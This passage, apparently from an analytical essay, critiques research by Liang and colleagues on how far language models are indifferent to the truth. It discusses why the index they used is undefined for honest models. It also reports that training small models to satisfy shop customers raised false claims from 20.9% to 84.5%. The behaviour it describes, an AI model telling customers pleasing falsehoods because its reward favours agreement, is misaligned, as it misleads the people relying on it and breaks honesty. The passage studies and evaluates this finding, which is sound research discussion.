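Results for larger models are harder to interpret. Liang and colleagues report an index of 0.952 for GPT-4o mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o. These scores are poor evidence that the models were indifferent to the truth, even though an index this high suggests almost total indifference. They were calculated only from scenarios in which the prompt had told the model about a drawback, such as the fund's high risk. A model that accepted what it was told would believe all of these statements, so its beliefs would hardly vary, and a correlation can't be calculated without variation. The index would therefore be undefined for a perfectly honest model that disclosed every drawback. The correlations for both models were also too weak to distinguish from zero.

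The evidence about training comes from two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, which are small and old by the standards of late 2026. The researchers also trained them to satisfy customers immediately, in a shop where a false "yes" pleases the customer. Companies train their chatbots on a much wider range of tasks and may penalise false claims, so the increase could be much smaller in a commercial model. Like Wen and colleagues' study of RLHF, the experiment shows what can happen when the reward favours a pleasing answer over a true one.

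The rise from 20.9% to 84.5% is stronger evidence than the rise in the index because it doesn't depend on measuring belief. The researchers decided what information the assistant had and then checked whether its claims matched that information. Anyone could repeat that test on a current model, even without access to its token probabilities.
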